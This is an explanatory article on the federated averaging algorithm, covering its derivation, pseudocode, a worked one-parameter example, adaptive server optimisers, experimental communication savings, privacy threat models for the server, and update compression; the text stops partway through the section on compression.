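# Federated averaging: how it works, why it saves communication, and what it reveals to the server

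## Training a model on data that stays on people's devices

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate devices or organisations, without first copying that data to a central computer. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the algorithm that started the field, and it and its variants are still among the most widely used. A central server sends the current model to a number of phones or other devices, called clients. Each client briefly trains the model on its own data and sends back the changed model, and the server averages the returned models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced both the name and the algorithm in *Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging* (2016), with phones in mind.

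The standard example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. To be useful, it has to learn from how people write to one another, and chat language differs a good deal from Wikipedia or published books. The best training data is therefore what people type on their phones, which includes passwords and private messages. This data needs no separate labelling, because the next word a person types is by definition the correct prediction. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google later used federated learning to train next-word prediction for Gboard, its phone keyboard.

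### How a keyboard model learns

A next-word model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest one that McMahan and colleagues tested had 4,950,544 of them. Given the last few words typed, the formula yields a probability for each of the 10,000 words in its vocabulary. Training means adjusting the parameters so that the word the person actually types next tends to get a high probability.

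The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted, so a smaller loss is better. For next-word prediction, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the person actually typed. Suppose someone types "see you" and then "tomorrow". If the model gave "tomorrow" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and it rises to about 3.0 if the probability was only 0.05.

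The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. To reduce the loss, the training program moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w)$$

Here $w$ is all the parameters together, $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla \ell(w)$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter of 0.30 whose gradient entry is 2 moves to 0.28. The gradient depends on the examples used to compute the loss, so a gradient that leaves the phone can carry information about what its owner typed.

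Computing the gradient over an entire dataset for every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. These steps are noisier but take much less computation, so many more of them fit into the same time. An epoch is one full pass through the data, so a phone that holds 600 examples and uses minibatches of 10 takes 60 steps per epoch.

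In a data centre, engineers can shuffle the whole dataset and draw each minibatch from anywhere in it. On phones they can't.

### The federated objective

Suppose there are $K$ clients, client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and the total is $n$. The aim is to find parameters that minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{\ell_{k,1}(w) + \ell_{k,2}(w) + \cdots + \ell_{k,n_k}(w)}{n_k}$$

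where $\ell_{k,1}(w)$ is the loss on client $k$'s first example, $\ell_{k,2}(w)$ the loss on its second, and so on, so that $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on that client. Multiplying $n_k/n$ by $1/n_k$ leaves $1/n$, so $f$ is just the average loss over every example on every device. It is the same quantity that an engineer would minimise after pooling all the data.

The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ is likewise the average of the clients' own gradients $\nabla F_k(w)$, with the same weights. A server can therefore take an exact gradient step on the pooled data after receiving only one gradient and one count from each client. In FedAvg, clients can take several steps before the server averages their models. The identity no longer holds in that case, so the justification for averaging has to come from experiments and subtler theory.

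Federated averaging weights each client by its number of examples, so a phone with 900 examples counts nine times as much as one with 100. In the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) doubt that treating all examples equally still makes sense when clients differ. One alternative is to cap how much any one person contributes, which also helps privacy. McMahan and colleagues did this in their largest experiment, where the clients were more than 500,000 people who had posted on a social network, and each could contribute at most 5,000 words.

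### What sets the problem apart

People were already training models across many machines in 2016. In the 2017 version of their paper, McMahan and colleagues named four properties that make the federated case different: non-IID data, unbalanced data, a very large number of clients, and limited communication.

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients when each client's examples are a random sample of the whole. Each client's average loss $F_k(w)$ is then a noisy estimate of $f(w)$, equal to it in expectation. Data on phones are not IID, because each phone holds what one person typed, so $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

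Avent and colleagues classify the ways data can be non-IID by how inputs and labels (the right answers) differ between clients. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same words with different pen strokes. Some labels may be common on one client and rare on another: certain emoji are popular with only one demographic, and kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos. The same label may go with different-looking inputs, such as parked cars in winter, which are covered in snow only in some regions. The same input may also call for different labels. If one person always follows "see you" with "tomorrow" and another always with "later", a shared keyboard model given only "see you" must divide its probability between the two. Avent and colleagues think that some personalisation may be essential in such cases, whereas one shared model is a sensible goal where only the inputs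 differ. They expect real datasets to contain a mixture of these differences, but most experiments with artificially divided data have tested only uneven labels, which a researcher can produce by sorting an existing dataset.

Some people type all day and others hardly at all, so the data is unbalanced, with a few clients holding a lot and many holding almost none. McMahan and colleagues expected the number of clients to be much larger than the average number of examples per client. Avent and colleagues put a typical data-centre job at 1 to 1,000 machines and a population of phones at up to ten billion.

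Limited communication shaped the algorithm more than any other property of this setting. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone would take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, join a small number of rounds per day (a round is one cycle of sending the model out, training locally and averaging), and upload at one megabyte per second or less. At four bytes per parameter, their next-word model is nearly 20 megabytes, so a single upload would take about 20 seconds at best. Computation takes very little time by comparison, because phone processors are fast and each phone's dataset is small. In a data centre, computation usually takes longer than communication. FedAvg does more computation on the phones so that it needs fewer uploads.

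Organisations such as hospitals and banks have since adopted the method too, and some of these conditions don't apply to them. Usually between 2 and 100 organisations train a model together. They are almost always online, and computation may limit them more than communication does, but their data still differ. Avent and colleagues call this cross-silo federated learning, as opposed to the cross-device kind on phones.

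### Where the idea came from

Researchers were averaging separately trained models before they applied the idea to data on phones. In *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron*, McDonald, Hall and Mann (2010) tried to speed up training of the perceptron, a simple classifier that adjusts its weights whenever it makes a mistake. They split the training data into ten pieces and trained a model on each in parallel. Training each model to the end and averaging once performed worse than ordinary training on all the data. They also constructed a four-example dataset on which this method fails. Two models each classify their own half correctly, but no weighted average of the two classifies all four examples correctly, even though a single perceptron could.

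Averaging repeatedly worked much better than averaging once. Each machine trained for one epoch, then the program averaged the weights and sent the result back to every machine for the next epoch. On a task of finding names in news text, this scored 87.9 out of 100, against 85.8 for a standard perceptron trained on all the data in one place. Apart from the setting, the method is very nearly FedAvg. McDonald and colleagues noted that repeated averaging creates more network traffic than averaging once, but they found this acceptable on a well-connected cluster.

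In *Parallel training of DNNs with Natural Gradient and Parameter Averaging* (2014), Povey, Zhang and Khudanpur used averaging to cut traffic between machines. The normal practice was to exchange parameters after every minibatch. They trained speech-recognition networks separately on several machines and averaged the parameters only every minute or two, typically after each machine had processed 400,000 samples. They reported that averaging did not work very well alone and needed a modified gradient step, and that the speed-up held only up to about four or eight graphics processors. Each machine received a random portion of the data, so the data was IID across machines.

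Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) introduced the privacy motive in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, which considers participants such as medical institutions that may not share records. Each participant trains for an epoch on its own data, calculates how much every parameter changed, and uploads a selected fraction of those changes, such as the largest, to a common server. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, they reported 99.14% accuracy when participants shared 10% of their parameters and 98.71% when they shared 1%, compared with 99.17% for pooled data and 93.16% for a participant training alone. In their experiments with many participants, however, each one held a random sample of the same size, and McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the earlier work had not considered unbalanced or non-IID data. The new part of FedAvg was less the averaging than the claim, supported by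 experiments, that averaging still works on such data.

### The privacy argument and the trust it leaves in place

McMahan and colleagues based their privacy case on data minimisation, a principle they took from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. It holds that a service should collect only what it needs for a particular purpose. Each client contributes an update, the difference between the model it returns and the model it received, which serves only to improve one model. The server can delete the update after use. It also doesn't need the sender's identity, so clients could in principle send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. A stored dataset is kept rather than deleted, and it is harder to anonymise because even with the names removed, someone may be able to identify people by matching it against other data.

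From this they concluded that federated learning is "strictly preferable" to logging the raw data centrally. That comparison is hard to dispute, but minimisation limits only what leaves the phone, not what a recipient can work out from it. They conceded that "some trust of the server" coordinating the training "is still required", and noted that with certain simple models an update reveals exactly which words a person has entered. Daly and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original paper, later described the systems of 2017 to 2020 as offering no formal anonymisation and as still liable to expose private information through updates.

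Decisions about real projects depend on how much trust federated learning requires. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the locally trained weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project was not extended. The Swedish position has since softened, on condition that the specific risks are assessed.

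### Honest-but-curious and malicious servers

Any such assessment must specify what the attacker can do. Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol exactly while its operator, or an intruder, tries to learn what they can from the messages it receives. Daly and colleagues illustrate the term with an attacker who cannot write and deploy new code on the server but can store everything that arrives and analyse it later.

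An attacker at the server is in a fairly strong position, because it knows every parameter of the model sent out at the start of the round and has the model each client returned. Subtracting one from the other gives each client's update. *Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks* (2023) states that the attacker may store and process each user's updates separately. Averaging alone therefore offers no protection against the server, which receives the individual updates before it averages them. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on reconstructing clients' data, adds the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps to what the attacker knows, and notes that public data resembling the clients' own is often available. The attacker does not have the clients' examples or, where a client takes several local steps, the separate gradients from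 those steps.

Under the restrictions Valadi and colleagues describe, the server does not change the model, the loss function, the training procedure or what runs on the client.

The operator of a malicious server might, for example, send clients a model altered to make their updates more revealing. *TIGER* (2026) reports that such attacks can extract substantially more information, but that clients who can audit the model or the protocol may detect them. Such an audit would not expose an honest-but-curious server, because every message it sends is correct.

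*TIGER* and *GUIDE* both call the honest-but-curious server the more realistic assumption. It probably is for a company mainly worried about a data breach or a prying employee. The argument that a malicious server would be detected is weaker on phones, because somebody would have to do the auditing. Daly and colleagues write that verifying which code runs on a device is possible but difficult, and few phone owners are likely to try.

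Some cases fall between the two. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), the server prescribes the model's architecture before training starts, including extra trainable components that make clients' images easier to recover. The paper still classes the server as honest-but-curious, on the grounds that the components improve the model's performance and the server doesn't interfere afterwards. The operator normally does choose the architecture, but a client has no good way to tell whether a design was chosen because it leaks data or because it works well. A successful attack on a model chosen because it leaks is also weak evidence about servers whose operators chose their models for ordinary reasons.

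## The algorithm, step by step

The gradient on the pooled data is the weighted average of the clients' own gradients, and the simplest federated algorithm uses this fact directly. At the start of round $t$, the server sends the current model $w_t$ to the clients. Client $k$ computes one gradient over all its examples, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and sends it back. The server then takes a single step:

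$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

McMahan and colleagues' *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (2016), the later title of the paper that introduced FedAvg, calls this FedSGD. Each round of communication produces only one step, but a neural network may need thousands.

### From averaging gradients to averaging models

FedAvg comes from rearranging that equation. Suppose each client takes the step itself and sends back the resulting model, $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta g_k$, in place of the gradient. The server averages the models with the same weights as before:

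$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta g_k) = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The last equality holds because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to 1. The server therefore ends up with the same model as with FedSGD. The upload is also the same size, since a model and a gradient both contain one number per parameter.

Each client now has an improved model of its own. It can compute a new gradient at that model, take another step, and repeat this many times before it sends anything. These are called local steps, and FedAvg is the algorithm in which clients take several of them per round.

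The equation above applies only to the first local step. After that step, the clients have different models, so they compute their gradients at different points.

*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes FedAvg as gradient descent with three changes: only some clients take part in each round, they compute gradients on minibatches, and they take several steps before sending an update to the server.

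### The full procedure

In the pseudocode below, $S_t$ is the cohort, meaning the clients the server selects for round $t$, and an arrow means "set the left side to the right side".

```
SERVER
  choose a starting model w_0
  for each round t = 0, 1, 2, ...
      m    <-  the larger of C*K and 1
      S_t  <-  m clients picked at random
      send w_t to every client in S_t
      for each client k in S_t, in parallel
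          w_{t+1}^k  <-  ClientUpdate(k, w_t)
      m_t      <-  total of n_k over the clients in S_t
      w_{t+1}  <-  total of (n_k / m_t) * w_{t+1}^k over the clients in S_t

ClientUpdate(k, w), on client k
  split the local examples into minibatches of size B
  repeat E times
      for each minibatch b
          w  <-  w - eta * (gradient of the loss on b, at w)
  return w
```

The server's last line averages over the cohort only, weighting each client by its share of the cohort's examples, $n_k/m_t$. Many descriptions of FedAvg get this wrong, as did the original paper through its third version, where the pseudocode summed over all $K$ clients with weights $n_k/n$. The fourth version has the formula given here, and a footnote identifies the earlier one as an error.

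Read literally, the old line includes a model from every client, even those that did no training in that round. A programmer might skip the absent clients but keep the old averaging weights. If a tenth of the clients took part, those weights would add up to about 0.1, and every parameter would shrink to about a tenth of its proper size.

### The settings

Four numbers control the procedure. The first, $C$, is the fraction of clients that take part in each round. With 100 clients and $C = 0.1$, ten take part, and $C = 0$ means that only one does. McMahan and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their smaller experiments. In the largest, which had more than 500,000 clients, 200 took part in each round.

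$E$ is the number of local epochs and $B$ the minibatch size. Together they determine how many local steps client $k$ takes per round:

$$u_k = \frac{E\, n_k}{B}$$

A client with 600 examples takes 12 steps if $E = 1$ and $B = 50$. Reducing $B$ to 10 gives 60 steps, and raising $E$ to 5 as well gives 300. FedSGD is the case in which $E = 1$ and $B$ is the whole local dataset, so $u_k = 1$. The papers write this batch size as $B = \infty$.

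The two ways of adding steps require different amounts of computation. Reducing the minibatch size from 50 to 10 gives five times as many steps, as does increasing the number of epochs from one to five. With smaller minibatches, the phone still processes each of its 600 examples once, whereas with five epochs it processes each one five times. McMahan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the minibatch size, $B$, first. Reducing it takes almost no extra time, as long as the minibatches remain large enough for the processor to work on many examples in parallel.

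The formula also means that clients with more data take more steps. In an experiment with Shakespeare's plays, each client held the lines of one speaking role, and with $E = 1$ and $B = 10$ a client took 7.4 steps on average. A client with ten times the average amount of text would take about 74 steps, and its model would also get ten times the weight in the average. Theoretical papers often avoid this complication. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, for example, uses a version in which every client takes the same number of steps.

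The learning rate $\eta$ still needs tuning by trial and error. For each configuration, McMahan and colleagues typically tried 11 to 13 values, each about 1.5 or 2.2 times the one before. The best value did not change much with the other settings, although in the largest experiment it was 18 for FedSGD and 9 for FedAvg.

### One round by hand

A model with one parameter $w$ is enough to show the arithmetic. There are two clients, both take part, and each uses its whole dataset as one minibatch. The model starts at $w = 1$, the learning rate is 0.5, and $E = 2$, so each client takes two local steps.

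| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1 | 3 |
| Average loss | $(w-2)^2/2$ | $w^2/2$ |
| Gradient | $w - 2$ | $w$ |
| Model received | 1 | 1 |
| After one local step | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After two local steps | 1.75 | 0.25 |

Client A's first gradient is $1 - 2 = -1$, so it moves to $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. There its gradient is $-0.5$, and it moves to 1.75. Client B moves from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Client A holds one of the four examples and client B holds three, so the server computes

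$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.75 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

The loss on the pooled data is $f(w) = \tfrac{1}{4}(w-2)^2/2 + \tfrac{3}{4}w^2/2$. Its gradient is $w - 0.5$, so the loss is lowest at $w = 0.5$. One round of FedAvg moved the model from 1 to 0.625, while one round of FedSGD would have moved it to 0.75. FedSGD would need a second round to reach 0.625, so the extra local step saves one round of communication here.

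The saving comes without bias here only because the two losses have the same curvature. Both gradients rise by 1 when $w$ rises by 1, so the average of the gradients at 1.5 and 0.5 equals the pooled gradient at the average model, $w = 0.75$. If the curvatures differ, this equality fails and local steps can bias the result.

The same example shows why the correction to the pseudocode matters. If the cohort contained only client B, the new model should be B's own, 0.25, because B holds all of the cohort's examples. The old weight of $3/4$ would give 0.1875 instead.

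### Why averaging parameters can work at all

For some models, averaging is safe. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, then for any two models $w$ and $w'$

$$f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}w + \tfrac{1}{2}w'\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}f(w')$$

When the loss is convex, the average of two models has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. Neural networks have no such guarantee because their losses are not convex. For example, the function $(w^2 - 1)^2$ is zero at both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, but it is 1 at their average, $w = 0$.

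McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on a small network with 199,210 parameters that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained two copies on separate random samples of 600 images each. Each copy took 240 steps on minibatches of 50, or 20 passes over its sample, which is about when such a network starts to overfit. They then blended the copies' weights, $w$ and $w'$, into $\theta w + (1-\theta)w'$ for 50 values of $\theta$ between $-0.2$ and 1.2, and measured the loss of each blend on the full training set. Setting $\theta = 0.5$ gives the plain average, while 0 and 1 give the two trained copies.

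The average was far worse than either copy when the two had started from different random parameters, but significantly better than either when they had started from the same ones. Each copy had begun to overfit its own 600 images, and averaging seems to have reduced that overfitting.

The difference probably arises because the units inside a network have no fixed order. One network may use its first unit to detect loops and its second to detect vertical strokes, while another does the reverse. Both networks work equally well, but averaging them parameter by parameter yields two units that each partly detect loops and partly detect vertical strokes. If the networks start from the same parameters, the same unit is more likely to detect the same feature in each.

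In FedAvg, every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$, so the favourable condition holds each time the server averages. The experiment is still modest evidence for the method as a whole, because it used one small network, a single averaging step, and IID data (both samples were drawn at random from the same dataset). It explains why averaging need not ruin a network, but it doesn't show how well averaging works when one client has only sevens and another only twos.

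### The averaged update as a gradient

One can also write the server's last line in terms of the clients' updates. If $\Delta_t$ is the weighted average of the cohort's updates,

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\,(w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

then the new model is simply $w_{t+1} = w_t + \Delta_t$. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, pointed out that this looks just like a gradient step in which $-\Delta_t$ is the gradient and the learning rate is 1. They call $-\Delta_t$ a pseudo-gradient. It isn't a true gradient because, as *FDA-Opt* (2025) notes, nobody obtained it by differentiating a loss function. The idea is older than federated learning, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) traces it to work on distributed speech recognition and on meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn new tasks quickly.

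Once the averaged update counts as a gradient, there is no reason why the learning rate has to be 1. The server can have its own rate, $\eta_s$, separate from the one the clients use:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s \Delta_t$$

In the two-client example, A's update is $+0.75$ and B's is $-0.75$, so $\Delta_t = -0.375$. A server learning rate of 1 gives 0.625 again, while 1.5 gives 0.4375, which is half as far from the optimum of 0.5. Real networks can also do better with a rate other than 1. In *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* (2025), 1.5 worked best of several rates tried on a small image-recognition network, but 1 worked best on a deeper one, ResNet-20.

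The server can also replace the plain step with a more elaborate optimiser. One option is momentum, in which the server keeps a running total of past updates and moves the model by that total:

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s v_t$$

With the usual $\beta = 0.9$, the weight of each update shrinks by 10% every round. Changes that recur every round build up to as much as ten times their original size, and changes that only reflect which clients were in the cohort tend to cancel.

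Adaptive optimisers go further and give every parameter its own step size. Adam, the best known, keeps a running average $a_t$ of the updates and another, $s_t$, of their squares, and Reddi and colleagues used it on the server under the name FedAdam:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s \frac{a_t}{\sqrt{s_t} + \tau}$$

The server divides separately for each parameter, and $\tau$ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Dividing per parameter helps most with text. Parameters tied to a rare word get almost no update from clients who never use it, so their $s_t$ stays small. When a client does use the word, the server divides by a small number and takes a large step. Reddi and colleagues also tested FedAdagrad and FedYogi, two relatives of Adam that accumulate the squares differently.

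They compared these methods on seven simulated tasks. For five of them the measure was accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the last 100 rounds:

| Task | FedAvg | With server momentum | FedAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, posts from the Stack Overflow forum | 19.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 44.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 72.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
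| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Next character, Shakespeare | 56.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

The gains are large on three tasks and close to zero on the other two. The FedAvg column already includes a tuned server learning rate, so the improvement comes from the optimisers. Part of the improvement is probably faster convergence, because every method ran for the same number of rounds. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that FedAvg needed over 200 rounds to converge in some experiments where adaptive server optimisers needed fewer than 50.

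Ease of tuning also matters, because trying many learning rates on real phones is slow. On the Stack Overflow next-word task, FedAdam and FedYogi worked well with many combinations of client and server learning rates, while momentum worked well with only a few. FedAdam and FedYogi add a third setting, $\tau$, but 0.001 was close to the best value on nearly every task.

Clients could run Adam themselves, but they usually don't. According to *FDA-Opt*, a single client has too little data for reliable running averages and often can't store them between rounds, because it may not take part again for a long time. The server receives the combined updates of a whole cohort and is available in every round. Keeping the clients' running averages synchronised would also double the communication, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*. With the optimiser on the server, the messages are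 the same size as in FedAvg.

Reddi and colleagues proved that their three adaptive methods converge on non-convex losses, even though they feed pseudo-gradients to optimisers designed for gradients. This needed proof because a pseudo-gradient generally doesn't equal the gradient of $f$, even on average, and the noise from each local step compounds over the following ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that the loss is smooth and that the clients' learning rate is small, and the limit on that rate gets tighter as clients take more local steps.

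### What current systems use

FedAvg was still the most common algorithm on phones and similar devices in 2024, according to *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024). In practice, this means the generalised form with a server optimiser. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the full procedure behind Google's phone keyboard. That procedure differs from the 2016 pseudocode in several ways.

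Training starts from a model that Google has already trained on public web pages. On one British English model, this saved about 1,000 rounds compared with starting from random parameters. Each phone in a cohort of at least 6,500 makes one pass over its data in minibatches and computes its update. If the update is longer than a fixed limit, the phone shrinks it to that limit. The server sums the updates, adds random noise for privacy, and divides by the target cohort size. It then applies momentum of 0.9 and its own learning rate.

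Dividing by cohort size gives every phone equal weight, however much its owner types. This suits the privacy mechanism, because the amount of noise depends on the most that any one phone can contribute. If heavy typists counted for more, that maximum would be higher and the server would have to add more noise.

Xu and colleagues call momentum important for model quality, and McMahan, Xu and Zhang kept the same value of 0.9. Google's choice of momentum over Adam is less odd than the results above may suggest, because on the Stack Overflow task, the closest to a keyboard, momentum alone accounted for 4.3 of the 5.7 percentage points that FedAdam gained over FedAvg.

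Google has since moved the computation off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer keyboard system in which phones upload their training data encrypted. Training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated parts of a computer that can prove which program they run and hide their memory from the operator. Training still proceeds in rounds, with cohorts of 6,500 in the reported experiments, but each phone uploads its data before training begins, so local steps no longer reduce the number of uploads.

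## How much communication local training saves

When clients train on their own devices, the number of bytes they upload over a whole training run is

$$R \times m \times d \times b$$

where $R$ is the number of rounds, $m$ is the cohort size, $d$ is the number of parameters in the model, and $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter, usually 4. The server sends the current model to every client in the cohort, so the same formula gives the bytes downloaded.

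A FedAvg round costs as many bytes as a FedSGD round, so the whole saving comes from needing fewer rounds.

A larger cohort adds bytes but hardly any time, because its clients upload simultaneously. A round lasts about as long as one client needs to download the model, train it and upload the result. McMahan and colleagues assumed that uploads run at 1 MB/s or less and that local computation takes almost no time. Under those assumptions, extra local steps are worthwhile if they save even one round.

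### The 2017 experiments

McMahan and colleagues counted how many rounds each setting took to reach a fixed accuracy on test data. In the first experiment, they shuffled the MNIST digits and gave 600 images to each of 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The model was a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with 1,663,370 parameters. Each parameter takes 4 bytes, so one upload is 6.65 MB. The last column below shows the total upload, which is 6.65 MB times ten clients times the number of rounds.

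| Local steps per round | Epochs ($E$) | Minibatch size ($B$) | Rounds to 99% accuracy | Total uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FedSGD) | 1 | 600 | 626 | 41.7 GB |
| 5 | 5 | 600 | 179 | 11.9 GB |
| 12 | 1 | 50 | 65 | 4.3 GB |
| 20 | 20 | 600 | 234 | 15.6 GB |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 34 | 2.3 GB |
| 300 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1.3 GB |
| 1,200 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 1.2 GB |

With 300 local steps per round, total uploads fall from about 42 GB to 1.3 GB. At 1 MB/s, the uploads would take about 70 minutes with FedSGD and a little over two minutes with FedAvg.

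Most of the savings come from the first twelve local steps, which cut the number of rounds almost tenfold. Going from 300 steps to 1,200 saves only two more rounds.

FedAvg also needed less computation here, which is surprising because it is meant to reduce communication by doing more computation. Under FedSGD, each client in the cohort processes its 600 images once per round, which makes 626 passes over the run. With $E = 5$ and $B = 10$, 20 rounds of five passes make 100. FedSGD uses 6,000 images, 600 from each of ten clients, to compute a single step, while a step based on ten images takes much less computation and is often nearly as useful. A good part of the saving therefore comes from small minibatches, which FedSGD can't exploit because each of its steps requires a round of communication.

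The largest saving was in predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with a model of 866,578 parameters and a target of 54% accuracy. When each client held the lines of one speaking role, FedSGD needed 3,906 rounds and FedAvg needed 41. That reduces total uploads from about 1.6 TB to 16 GB. When the text was shuffled and divided equally among the clients, the rounds fell from 2,488 to 192, a factor of 13 instead of 95.

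Surprisingly, FedAvg did better on the less uniform data. McMahan and colleagues suggest that this is because a few roles have a lot of text, which makes long local training on them especially valuable. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two versions differ both in how much text each client has and in how similar the clients' text is. The ratio is also larger partly because FedSGD was slower on the data split by role.

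On CIFAR-10, each of 100 clients held 500 randomly chosen training photographs. Ordinary SGD with minibatches of 100 needed 99,000 steps to reach 85% accuracy, and FedAvg with 50 local steps per round needed 2,000 rounds. If every SGD step takes a round of communication, FedAvg needs about 50 times fewer rounds. It sends only about five times fewer bytes, because an SGD step requires an upload from one client while each FedAvg round used ten, for totals of 99,000 and 20,000 uploads. FedSGD is a better baseline because it also used ten clients per round. No FedSGD result is available at 85%, but at 82% it needed 6,600 rounds and FedAvg needed 630, so FedAvg reduced both rounds and bytes by a factor of about ten.

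The largest experiment, which was also the closest to a real keyboard, used 10 million social-network posts by more than 500,000 authors. The target was for the model's first guess at the next word to be correct 10.5% of the time. FedSGD needed 820 rounds to reach it, and FedAvg needed 35. With 200 clients per round and 19.8 MB per upload, that is 3.2 TB of total uploads for FedSGD and 139 GB for FedAvg. FedAvg used 7,000 client updates, so at most 1.4% of the authors had contributed when the model reached the target.

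None of these counts include the communication needed to find a good learning rate. A team that tried 11 values on real phones would use far more communication on the search than on the final run. The models were also small and the accuracy targets modest. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers of the time reached 96.5%.

A higher target accuracy would not necessarily have reduced the advantage, though. On the digits, FedSGD levelled off at 99.22% accuracy after 1,200 rounds and had not improved after 6,000, while FedAvg reached 99.44% in 300. The distribution of the data matters more than the target. When most clients had only two of the ten digits, FedAvg reduced the number of rounds for the convolutional network by a factor of 2.8 at best.

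### Adding clients instead of local steps

The server could also try to save rounds by including more clients in each. McMahan and colleagues tested this on the shuffled digits with their smaller network of 199,210 parameters, one local epoch and minibatches of 10. The total uploads below are the number of rounds multiplied by the cohort size.

| Clients per round | Rounds to 97% accuracy | Total uploads |
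|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 316 |
| 10 | 87 | 870 |
| 20 | 77 | 1,540 |
| 50 | 75 | 3,750 |
| 100 | 70 | 7,000 |

Going from one client to ten cut the rounds by a factor of 3.6, but going from ten to 100 saved only another 17 rounds. Averaging cancels random differences between the clients' updates, and ten clients seem to be enough to cancel most of them. The convolutional network showed the same pattern, with 50 rounds for one client, 18 for ten, 20 or 50 clients, and 16 for all 100. (The paper gives both 18 and 20 rounds for ten clients with the same settings, so a difference of a round or two means little.)

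Training with one client per round transfers the fewest bytes in total. A larger cohort only shortens the run, and the total bytes transferred rise rapidly as the cohort grows.

### Sending fewer bits

Local steps reduce $R$. Compression reduces $b$ or $d$, and because the factors multiply, engineers can combine the two.

Quantisation means sending each number with fewer bits. A client finds a common scale for a block of numbers, rounds each number to one of a fixed set of levels, and sends the scale and each number's level. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and the message is about a quarter of its 32-bit size. In *MUFFLe* (2026), with four clients per round, FedAvg needed 310 MB of total uploads to reach a target accuracy on MNIST without compression, and 75 MB with 8-bit quantisation. Total uploads also fell to about a quarter, so training with quantisation needed almost no extra rounds.

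Sending updates with too few bits per number makes the trained model worse. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that trained a network of only 22,000 parameters and exchanged updates after every 50 local steps. Compared with a perfect connection, 5 bits per number raised the final loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8%, and 3 bits by 5.2%. In a separate test on a language model of 70 million parameters, even 1 bit did no harm early in training. Tests that stop early can therefore make coarse rounding look safer than it is.

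Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes, and treating the rest as zero. Each number must be sent with its position. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a large language model over the internet with a scheme that divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each. A position within a block takes 12 bits, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and each value takes another 2. A block therefore shrinks from $4{,}096 \times 32 = 131{,}072$ bits to $64 \times 14 = 896$, a factor of 146.

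Dropping 98% of an update every round would lose a lot of information, so these schemes usually add error feedback. The client keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to its next update:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \mathrm{compress}(\Delta + \beta e), \qquad e \leftarrow \Delta + \beta e - \hat{\Delta}$$

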